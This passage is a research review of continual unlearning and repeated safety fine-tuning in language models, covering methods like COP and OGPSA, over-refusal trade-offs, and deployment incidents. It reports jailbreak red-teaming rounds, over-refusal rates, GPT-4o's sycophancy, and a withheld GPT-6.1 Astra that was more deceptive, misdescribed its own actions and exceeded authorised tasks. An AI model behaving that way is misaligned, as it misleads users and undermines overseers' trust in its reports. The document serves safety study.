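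Large changes to a model's weights can damage its general ability, but Xu and colleagues argue that very small ones leave the removed content easy to recover. They make the same objection to methods that confine all changes to a few parameters or, like O³, leave the original weights alone. A developer therefore can't solve the problem of accumulation just by making every change as small as possible.

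### Keeping new removals away from old ones

ALKN is designed to use different weights for different requests, but every input passes through the whole network, so changes to separate weights can still affect the same behaviour. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, October 2026) separates the inputs instead. Its method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), records the main directions of the signals each layer receives from removed content, then subtracts those directions from every later weight change.

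Suppose a layer has two weights, and all the content removed so far produces inputs along (1, 0). If the next request calls for a change of (0.3, 0.4), COP applies only (0, 0.4). The layer responds to the earlier content exactly as before, so the new request neither restores that content nor suppresses it further. COP protects the result of earlier deletions with geometry similar to what AlphaEdit uses to protect knowledge that should stay. The guarantee of an unchanged response is exact only under strict conditions, which the experiments relaxed by recording a limited number of directions and letting the training algorithm adjust each change after the projection.

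The tests on TOFU used five unlearning requests, each covering two authors. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens in the removed answers that the model still predicts correctly.

| Llama-3.2-3B after five TOFU requests | Utility (0.667 before) | Exact memorisation (0.99 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.224 | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.566 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.456 | 0.52 |
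| NPO with COP | 0.571 | 0.56 |
| O³ | 0.639 | 0.91 |
| ALKN | 0.040 | 0.17 |

NPO gives the fairest comparison because it removed similar amounts with and without COP. Without COP, utility fell by 0.018 at the second request, and then by 0.048, 0.044 and 0.092. With COP, it fell by 0.010 to 0.012 each time. The projection apparently eliminated most of the acceleration and left a small, steady loss, which suggests that interference between requests caused much of the extra damage. Gradient ascent also kept more utility with COP, but it removed far less, so that comparison does not show a gain at equal forgetting.

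Belieni and colleagues conclude that neither O³ nor ALKN maintained both forgetting and utility. On TOFU, O³ preserved utility but left most of the content in place, probably because its detector missed many questions about the removed authors. On facts about real people, O³ forgot effectively, but its utility fell from 0.497 to 0.062. ALKN lost nearly all its utility on TOFU. On facts about real people, its utility fell to 0.070 at the first request, so accumulation did not cause that drop.

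That result conflicts with the 87% that ALKN kept in its original tests and with its reasonable scores after 300 requests in the experiments on FIT. The three studies used different models and kinds of request, and researchers may not find the best settings for a rival method, although Belieni and colleagues say they tuned every method. At the least, ALKN's success does not transfer reliably to new conditions. The evidence for COP itself comes from one random seed, five requests and models with up to three billion weights, and it includes no attempts to recover the removed content.

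COP also has a limit, because each request adds protected directions (up to 256 per layer in these experiments) and later requests can use only the directions that remain. Many matrices in the one-billion-weight Llama model take 2,048 inputs, so eight requests at the maximum would leave no directions in them to change. Recording fewer directions delays this but protects earlier removals less. This is a form of technical debt in the strict sense, since each fix leaves less room for the next, although the safeguard causes it rather than damage to the model.

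### Redoing all the requests from the original model

A developer can return to the original model and unlearn all the requests so far in one run, rather than apply each new removal to an already modified model. Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared this joint approach with sequential unlearning at similar levels of forgetting. As the number of requests grew, utility declined only mildly with joint unlearning but drastically with sequential unlearning. The joint run still has to remove everything, so its decline estimates how much utility is lost to the removals themselves. Most of the additional loss in sequential unlearning comes from applying the removals one after another.

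They nevertheless call the joint procedure unrealistic. It requires the developer to keep all the content people have asked to have deleted, along with an original model that can still reproduce it. For private data, that may defeat the purpose of the request. Unlearning by gradient steps has no equivalent of the running sums, which are all that batch-equivalent editing needs to keep.

The amount of computation is a further obstacle. Restarting after each of 300 requests means processing 45,150 requests in total, because each run repeats all the earlier ones. Restarting after every 30 requests reduces the total to 1,650, but leaves some content in the model until the next restart. These objections are weaker for joint safety repair. A developer has good reason to keep old attack prompts and examples of safe answers for testing, and can reuse them in a new round of post-training. A filter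 outside the model can handle an urgent fault in the meantime.

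## Experiments on repeated safety fixes

Far fewer experiments cover repeated safety fixes than repeated fact edits or unlearning requests. The existing ones measure how a new fix can undo an older one, reduce general ability, or cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The most common protection is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training into each new round.

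### Three fixes in turn on one small model

Arif and colleagues, who developed the learned prefix that steers a model without changing its weights, ran the most direct test of repeated safety fixes. They trained one 50-token prefix for Llama-2-7B, first to stop the model from continuing a text with toxic language, then to reduce gender bias in text about people at work, and finally to make the model refuse harmful requests.

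They also tried two other ways of combining the fixes. Stacking freezes each finished prefix and trains a new one to go after it, so three prefixes end up in front of the user's text. Averaging trains three prefixes separately and takes the mean of their values. The two-fix rows below come from a separate experiment that used replay.

| Prefix on Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate | Gendered language score | Safe responses to harmful requests |
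|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 | 10% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 0.70 | not given |
| One prefix, two fixes in turn | 58% | 0.03 | not given |
| One prefix, three fixes in turn | 85% | 0.18 | 94% |
| Two stacked prefixes | 83% | 0.15 | not given |
| Three stacked prefixes | 93% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Average of three prefixes | 99% | 0.56 | 8% |

To measure forgetting, Arif and colleagues take a score $m_i$ for fix $i$ on which lower is better, and calculate

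$$F_i = m_i(\text{after the later fixes}) - m_i(\text{just after fix } i)$$

For toxicity, $F$ is $0.85 - 0.43 = 0.42$ with one retrained prefix and $0.50$ with stacked ones. $F$ has to be read alongside the size of the original improvement, because a fix that never worked also scores zero. With one retrained prefix, the toxicity fix initially lowered the toxic rate by 57 percentage points, but only 15 points of that reduction remained after the other two fixes.

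The toxic rate is a strict measure because, on the usual definition, a prompt counts as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, rates of 43% and 85% would correspond to about 2% and 7% of single continuations. A less extreme measure, the toxicity of each prompt's worst continuation averaged across prompts, followed a similar pattern. It fell from 0.84 to 0.41 with the toxicity fix and rose again to 0.71 after all three fixes.

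### Why frozen prefixes and replay did not protect the first fix

Leaving a fix's parameters unchanged does not guarantee that the fix keeps working. Stacking prefixes left the first one unchanged, yet the toxicity fix weakened more than when the researchers kept retraining a single prefix. This is probably because the model draws on all three prefixes at once when it processes the user's text, which comes after them, so a later prefix can outweigh an earlier one.

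Replay did little to preserve the toxicity fix either. In the two-fix experiment, Arif and colleagues trained the prefix against bias both without replay and with it, drawing half of the replay run's examples from the toxicity training. The toxic rate rose from 43% to 58% in both cases. Replay did help with gendered language, where the final score was 0.03 instead of 0.09, and it made the text more fluent, with a perplexity of 7.5 instead of 15.5 on the toxicity prompts.

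The appendix describes sequential training on three fixes with and without replay, but its results include only one row for sequential training, which isn't labeled as either version. The rise from 58% after two fixes to 85% after three may therefore reflect a change in replay as well as the third fix.

The paper's abstract calls the prefixes "composable", meaning that a vendor could combine several of them. In the appendix, however, Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies they tried cannot keep all earlier fixes while adding new ones.

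### How far the three-fix result reaches

The loss of the toxicity fix is much too large to be chance, since it affected about 50 of 120 prompts, but some smaller differences are less certain. Arif and colleagues describe the averaged prefix as worse than no prefix on harmful requests because it gave 8% safe responses compared with 10%. The difference is about two prompts out of 77, so the averaged prefix probably had no effect. The gap between 85% and 93% toxicity is about ten prompts, and Arif and colleagues do not report repeating the three-fix series with other random seeds or in another order.

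The bias figures should also be read with caution. Arif and colleagues use two measures, one for explicitly gendered words and one for hidden preferences in the model's predictions. The two scores differ for the unpatched model but are identical to two decimal places in every sequential and stacked row, so the table may show one combined score in both columns.

A larger limitation is that all three fixes are in a removable prefix, and Llama-2-7B's weights never changed. A 50-token prefix has only 0.2 million parameters, so three fixes may interfere with each other there in a way they would not in seven billion weights. Limited space cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the three stacked prefixes had three times as many parameters and kept less of the toxicity fix than the single prefix did.

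The tasks may conflict, since the toxicity test involves continuing a piece of text, while the last fix trains the model to refuse a request. A series of fixes that all concerned requests might interfere less. There is also no over-refusal score for the series, so the 100% rate of safe responses with stacked prefixes could partly reflect a tendency to refuse too much.

Arif and colleagues report MMLU scores, a measure of general ability, for single toxicity patches but not after two or three fixes. Llama-2-7B fell from 45.7% to 45.1% and Llama-3-8B from 66.0% to 65.9%, which is practically no change. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, fell from 49.4% to 44.0% while its toxic rate dropped from 88.3% to 1.7%, so a very strong fix can noticeably reduce general ability. After the three-fix series, perplexity on harmful requests rose from 3.6 to 10.3, which they interpret as poorer text. Part of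 the rise could come from the switch to refusals, since the averaged prefix, which hardly ever refused, scored 3.3.

### Safety training that changes the weights

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, measured how two rounds of safety training that change the weights affect general ability in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first round was supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Both rounds drew on the same collection of 10,000 safety examples, so they amount to one fix applied in two stages.

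Their remedy, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), is related to the projections in AlphaEdit and COP. At intervals during training, it takes a small sample of general examples and calculates the directions in which a change to the weights would affect the model's error on them. It then removes those directions from each safety update:

$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^T g$$

Here $g$ is the change that training on the safety examples would make, and the columns of $U$ are the protected directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose a model has two weights, $g$ is (1, 0), and general ability depends on the direction (0.8, 0.6). OGPSA applies (0.36, −0.48). It changes the second weight, which the safety examples did not involve, to cancel the effect on general ability of changing the first. Safety training also makes less progress per step, because the first weight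 moves only about a third as far.

The table shows some of the results for the Qwen model. StrongReject measures how safely a model handles harmful requests, IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that small models rarely get right.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
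| After fine-tuning | 90.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 72.0 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| Both, with general examples mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| Both, using LoRA | 100 | 29.4 | 0 | 64.8 |
| Both, with OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Safety training reduced instruction-following by 12 points but barely affected MMLU. Some of the loss on SimpleQA may come from the model declining to answer more often rather than from lost knowledge.

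Sun and colleagues describe the losses as cumulative, which can be checked against their results for single rounds. On the Qwen model, fine-tuning alone lowered the IFEval score by 7.0 points and DPO alone lowered it by 1.1, while the two in sequence lowered it by 12.4, more than the sum of the separate losses. On the Llama model, the sequence did no more harm than DPO alone. DPO lowered the score from 67.3 to 41.2, and fine-tuning followed by DPO lowered it to 43.3. This is weak evidence that safety training becomes more damaging when repeated, because it comes from only two stages, two models and a test of about 540 prompts.

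One attempt to limit the damage was to mix 10,000 general examples into the training, a form of replay. This restored the SimpleQA score, but the StrongReject score fell from 95.5 to 73.2. Another attempt, using LoRA, gave the best StrongReject score but by far the worst ability, so training few parameters doesn't guarantee a small side effect.

OGPSA recovered nearly all of the IFEval loss on the Qwen model and about 60% of it on the Llama model. It also made the Llama model somewhat less safe, with its StrongReject score falling from 99.9 to 94.5. The Qwen model's final MMLU score was slightly lower with OGPSA than with unprotected training.

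OGPSA's protection holds only for small steps and for the abilities in the sample. In tests with DPO on the Qwen model, sampling only examples of helpful answers left the SimpleQA score at 1.9, while sampling only examples about truthfulness brought it back to 3.2. The protected directions also shift as the weights change. When Sun and colleagues calculated them only once, at the start, SimpleQA ended at 1.5, about the same as with no protection, compared with 3.4 when they recalculated every five steps. A vendor could therefore not calculate these directions once at release and rely on them through years of patches.

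The main results don't seem to test for over-refusal. They include XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests and 200 unsafe ones, but nearly all the scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests they cover only the 200 unsafe requests.

### Returning to the first model in every round

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) set an attacking model against a defending one for two rounds. In each round, the attacker searched for prompts that got past the defender's refusals, and the researchers then trained the defender to refuse them. The starting defender, RR, was already one of the models most resistant to such prompts.

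To limit forgetting, they trained each new defender from RR instead of from the latest defender. They used the successful attacks they had collected, along with 20,000 ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness. The second defender is therefore one change away from the original model instead of two.

| | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of CodeAttack, known from the start | 68.5% | 0% | 0% |
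| Success of Simple Adaptive Attack, not used in training | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 57.2 | 51.2 | 50.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 28.7 | 38.4 | 42.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 60.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Average of 11 ability tests | 56.2 | 56.1 | 56.3 |

The second defender still resisted every known attack in the test set, so the second round undid none of the first round's fixes. New attacks by the evolving attacker also became much less effective. Against the original defender, the attacker succeeded on 55% of its goals at first and on 73% after training. Its success rate fell to 4% against the first new defender, rose to 9% as it adapted, and fell to 7% against the second.

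Wang and colleagues conclude from the average score that the defender kept its helpfulness. That average combines losses of six or seven points in arithmetic, instruction-following and one programming test with large gains in the other programming test and in recognising hateful text. Nearly all of the losses occurred in the first of the two rounds. One would expect this if each defender starts afresh from the same model, but two rounds are too few to confirm it. Wang and colleagues also did not train a defender in the ordinary sequential way for comparison, so the benefit of restarting remains an inference.

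It is unclear how repeated safety fixes affect a model's responses to harmless requests. Wang and colleagues added XSTest to the training examples to prevent over-refusal, so it is unsuitable for testing these defenders, and their main results include no other over-refusal score. *LifeAlign* (2025), which proposes a memory-based method for aligning a model repeatedly, does penalize needless refusals. Its rubric gives an empty answer or a refusal to an ordinary safe prompt 1 out of 10, the lowest score.

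### Two kinds of replay and their cost in over-refusal

Between safety fixes, a deployed model may receive updates unrelated to safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In all six possible orders, the final model complied with more harmful requests from the HarmBench test than the original had. The average compliance rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

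The damage from a task depended on its place in the series, but not in a consistent direction. Science questions raised Llama's rate of harmful answers by about 5 points when they came first and by 13 or 22 points when they came last. Code raised the rate by 25 points when it came first but lowered it by 3 or 14 points when it came last. Repeated updates therefore don't necessarily do more harm each time, and testing only one order can be misleading.

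The main purpose of the study was to separate two things that replay can do. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious, with helpful answers. They trained the model with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{original}}$$

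The term $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the model's error in reproducing the supplied safe answers, and training on it is called exposure. The term $L_{\text{original}}$ measures how far the model's scores for each possible next token have moved from the original model's on the same examples, and training on it is called distillation. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 turns each term off or on.

| Average of three task orders | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
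|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Exposure | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

The harmless requests in this table come from XSTest. On OR-Bench-hard, a harder set of harmless requests, exposure raised Mistral's refusals from 13.0% to 66.4%, while distillation raised them only to 18.1%. Scores on the three new tasks were similar under all the methods, so a developer who tested only those tasks would not have noticed the increase in refusals.

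Distillation preserves the original model's behavior, including its faults. This is mostly desirable for Llama, but the original Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests, and distillation kept nearly all of that fault. Distillation also preserved the original Llama's tendency to refuse OR-Bench-hard requests, 72.4% of which it refused. In a series of safety patches, a developer who used the most recent model as the standard would preserve its accumulated faults along with its fixes.

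The mixture of examples gives some control over the balance between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. With both terms on, an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests lowered Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points in the two task orders tested, and raised the rate at which it answered harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

Replay worked far better here than in the experiments with prefixes, although safety examples made up only about 9% of the training data. Possible reasons are that learning to summarise German does not conflict with refusing harmful requests, that the training changed matrices throughout the model, and that every round included the safety examples. The results do not show that replay would protect one safety fix from another.

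Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also looked for an internal sign that safety was intact by computing a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average internal signals for harmful and harmless prompts. In Mistral, distillation kept this direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, while exposure reduced it to 0.72. Yet the model trained with exposure answered far fewer harmful requests than the distilled one, so checking that the refusal direction is stable is a poor substitute for testing the model's behaviour.

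SafeLoRA, a filter on weight changes, produced a similar trade-off. The researchers applied it after training on the tasks alone. It keeps only the part of a suspicious change that fits the difference between a model's weights before and after its original instruction training. SafeLoRA reduced Llama's harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised its refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting did not help Mistral, though a stricter one did in one task order.

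### Ten safety failures in one model

Researchers working with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the broadest collection of safety fixes in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original deception score and a perfect one.

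In these main experiments, which used five models with two to seven billion weights, the agents fixed each fault separately. The main text reports no attempt to merge the fixes into one model.

In other experiments, Chen and colleagues treated all ten faults in a single model at the same time rather than in succession. Two teams of 12 agents each spent a week on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, looking for training that improved all ten scores at once. Chen and colleagues report that both succeeded. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, testing more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a combined measure of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training.

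Chen and colleagues chose joint training for the Claude experiment because repairing one fault can worsen another. They rejected any solution that made one of the ten faults significantly worse or increased refusals of harmless requests. The results suggest that ten safety goals can coexist in one model if the developer trains for all of them together, which makes incompatible goals a less likely explanation when a sequence of fixes fails. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

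Their check on general ability would also need to change before a developer could use it for a series of patches. It rejects a fix for one of the small models only if the loss on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval is clearly larger than chance variation. That is reasonable for one fix, but if a developer compares each patch only with the version before it, ten one-point losses could each pass as noise and add up to ten points. Comparing every version with the original release would reveal the total loss.

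### The longest series of safety fixes

Arif and colleagues used three prefixes, the longest series of different safety fixes in these experiments, without changing the weights. Sun and colleagues changed the weights twice in succession, but for the same purpose. Wang and colleagues ran two rounds but restarted each time. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made three successive updates, but these were not safety fixes. Longer series may exist elsewhere, but these are far shorter than the ones in work on unlearning, where one experiment applied 300 requests in turn, and on fact editing, where the longest runs reached two million edits.

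A longer test could use the separate fixes found by the agents of Chen and colleagues, and it would need fairly little compute. The agents developed three of these fixes, against flattery, reward hacking and instructions hidden in documents, on the same model, Qwen3.5-2B. An experimenter could apply the three in all six orders, run every safety test and a test of over-refusal after each step, and compare the results with those of a copy trained on all three together. At half an hour of training per fix, the 18 sequential steps would take about nine hours on one graphics processor.

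## Records of deployed models that were updated many times

Laboratory experiments on successive safety fixes stop after two or three steps. Companies update their deployed models more times than that, and some have published accounts of updates that went wrong. These accounts cover large commercial models, which almost none of the experiments do, but they are a poor sample because a company usually writes one after users have noticed a problem. Outsiders also can't check them against the weights. The accounts are mainly useful for locating a fault, which may lie in the weights, in the training data and reward signals that produced them, or in the prompts and software around the model.

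### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users combined several changes to training, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one updated model, and evaluate that model for launch.

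Each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on it probably encouraged sycophancy.

Separate tests can miss this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If the developer adds only one of them, the honest answer still leads by 0.6, so each signal passes its test. If the developer adds all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and reinforcement learning starts to strengthen flattery. The training algorithm works correctly throughout, and it would produce the same flattery from an undamaged starting model.

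Before launch, the model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead, completing the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, which OpenAI regarded as a safety concern as well as an annoyance. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

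OpenAI's rollback to the previous model would have worked whatever the cause of the fault, so its success does not help identify that cause. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI attributes the fault to the training recipe, but it gives no results for models trained with individual changes left out. The updates may not have accumulated in GPT-4o's weights, since each may have started again from the base model. The case is reasonable evidence that changes that look harmless can conflict when combined, but not that repeated updates degrade a model's weights.

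### A habit that passed from one model to the next

A fault in the training recipe can carry over from one model to later ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit through several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that in all other responses.

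The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words. The signal tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI describes a loop in which reinforcement learning rewards the habit, the model shows it more often, and developers reuse some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5.

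OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, beginning with "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

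Restarting from an earlier checkpoint would not have removed this habit, because the examples and rewards used for the next round also contained it. A developer who restarts for every release can therefore still accumulate faults. The instruction in Codex is the kind of quick fix that creates technical debt in software, because someone has to decide when a repaired model no longer needs it.

The goblins did little harm and involved no loss of general ability. They were also easy to count once someone thought to look for them. A slow change in how readily a model admits mistakes could spread in the same way and would be much harder to measure.

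### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

Outsiders have tried to measure changes in deployed models by asking the same questions at different times. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then ran ChatGPT. The models are now out of date, but the dispute over the results is still useful because it concerns how to interpret a falling score.

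| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code without the surrounding text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions from a US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
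| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same sensitive questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78.0% | 31.0% |

GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction on some tests. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, for example, and it answered slightly more of the sensitive questions.

The code results depend heavily on the scoring. The June version of GPT-4 placed formatting marks around its code, which an automatic checker rejected. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved nine more problems than the March version had, though the test had only 50. The jump from 1.2% to 37.8% is also partly due to formatting, because the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a format the search software could not read.

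An average can hide changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. The June version of GPT-4 corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the common reading of the study, that GPT-4 had become less capable. They distinguished ability from behaviour. A model may have an ability that a particular prompt doesn't bring out, and later training can reveal or suppress abilities. The first version of the study had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. In their view, GPT-4 had replaced one guess with another.

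Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include equal numbers of primes and composites, which produced the results in the table. The March version still scored 84%. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew their composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March version could reject 16,450, for example, because it is even.

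The revised results also support the objection. The March version of GPT-4 beat the June version by 33 percentage points when Chen and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, but by only nine points when they asked just for an answer. The June version largely stopped writing out its steps even when asked, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore came with a change in how GPT-4 responded to one instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability.

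Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company's program may break if it depends on the model's old behaviour. They also expect a model's abilities to stay largely the same, because developers do not repeat pre-training. That is reasonable for a single careful update, but it is not guaranteed. In the experiments on repeated fine-tuning and editing, further changes to the weights of small models sometimes destroyed abilities that pre-training had given them.

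The results on sensitive questions look like those of a successful safety patch, and Chen and colleagues think OpenAI had probably strengthened GPT-4's protections. It is unclear whether the patch also caused the losses elsewhere, because OpenAI may have made many other changes in those three months and the study did not include a version of GPT-4 with only the safety changes. James Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

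Two dates are also too few to show whether degradation accumulates over many updates. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a record of monthly and daily tests of ChatGPT on questions from 21 benchmarks. Such a record can show when a score changed and whether it recovered, but not what the developer did. The project explicitly set aside the question of why ChatGPT changes.

### Two declines in Claude's quality

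A model's answers can also get worse when its weights have not changed. In August 2025, more and more people complained about answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the software and hardware settings used to run the models. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how requests were distributed. Another fault gave high probabilities to tokens that should have had low ones, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors.

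The last fault involved technical debt in ordinary program code, where an old workaround made a later repair harder. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they repaired what they believed was the underlying problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the method failed could depend on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

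The second decline, in March and April 2026, affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes:

| Date of change | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| 26 March | Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
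| 16 April | An instruction limiting the length of Claude's text | Worse code, in combination with other prompt changes |

Anthropic reversed or repaired all three by 20 April. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights were also unaffected.

The length instruction is the closest of these cases to a behavioural patch. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic added a line to the prompt limiting it to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no regression. Staff later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction had reduced the quality of the code without changing the model's weights,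 and Anthropic could undo it by deleting a sentence.

In both periods, the causes overlapped and affected different users at different times, which together looked from outside like one broad decline. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints with its usual tests. In 2025 this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault could spoil a conversation without much effect on a benchmark score. Strange characters, repetition and forgetfulness are also symptoms of models damaged by long series of edits, so user reports of them are weak evidence about the weights until someone has ruled out faults in the surrounding software.

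### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had been authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. It had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The original press report did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

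The model had also improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The article describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. A model trained to persist may be less inclined to stop and ask permission. One round of training with badly balanced goals could produce that result, and none of these reports describes a long series of patches. The case shows a developer withholding a version that had become less safe, but it provides no evidence that accumulated updates caused the decline.

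OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes stronger safeguards but does not report whether OpenAI trained the new model from the base model of GPT-6.1, the withheld version, or from GPT-6.1's final weights. Any damage from GPT-6.1's post-training could persist only if OpenAI started from the final weights.

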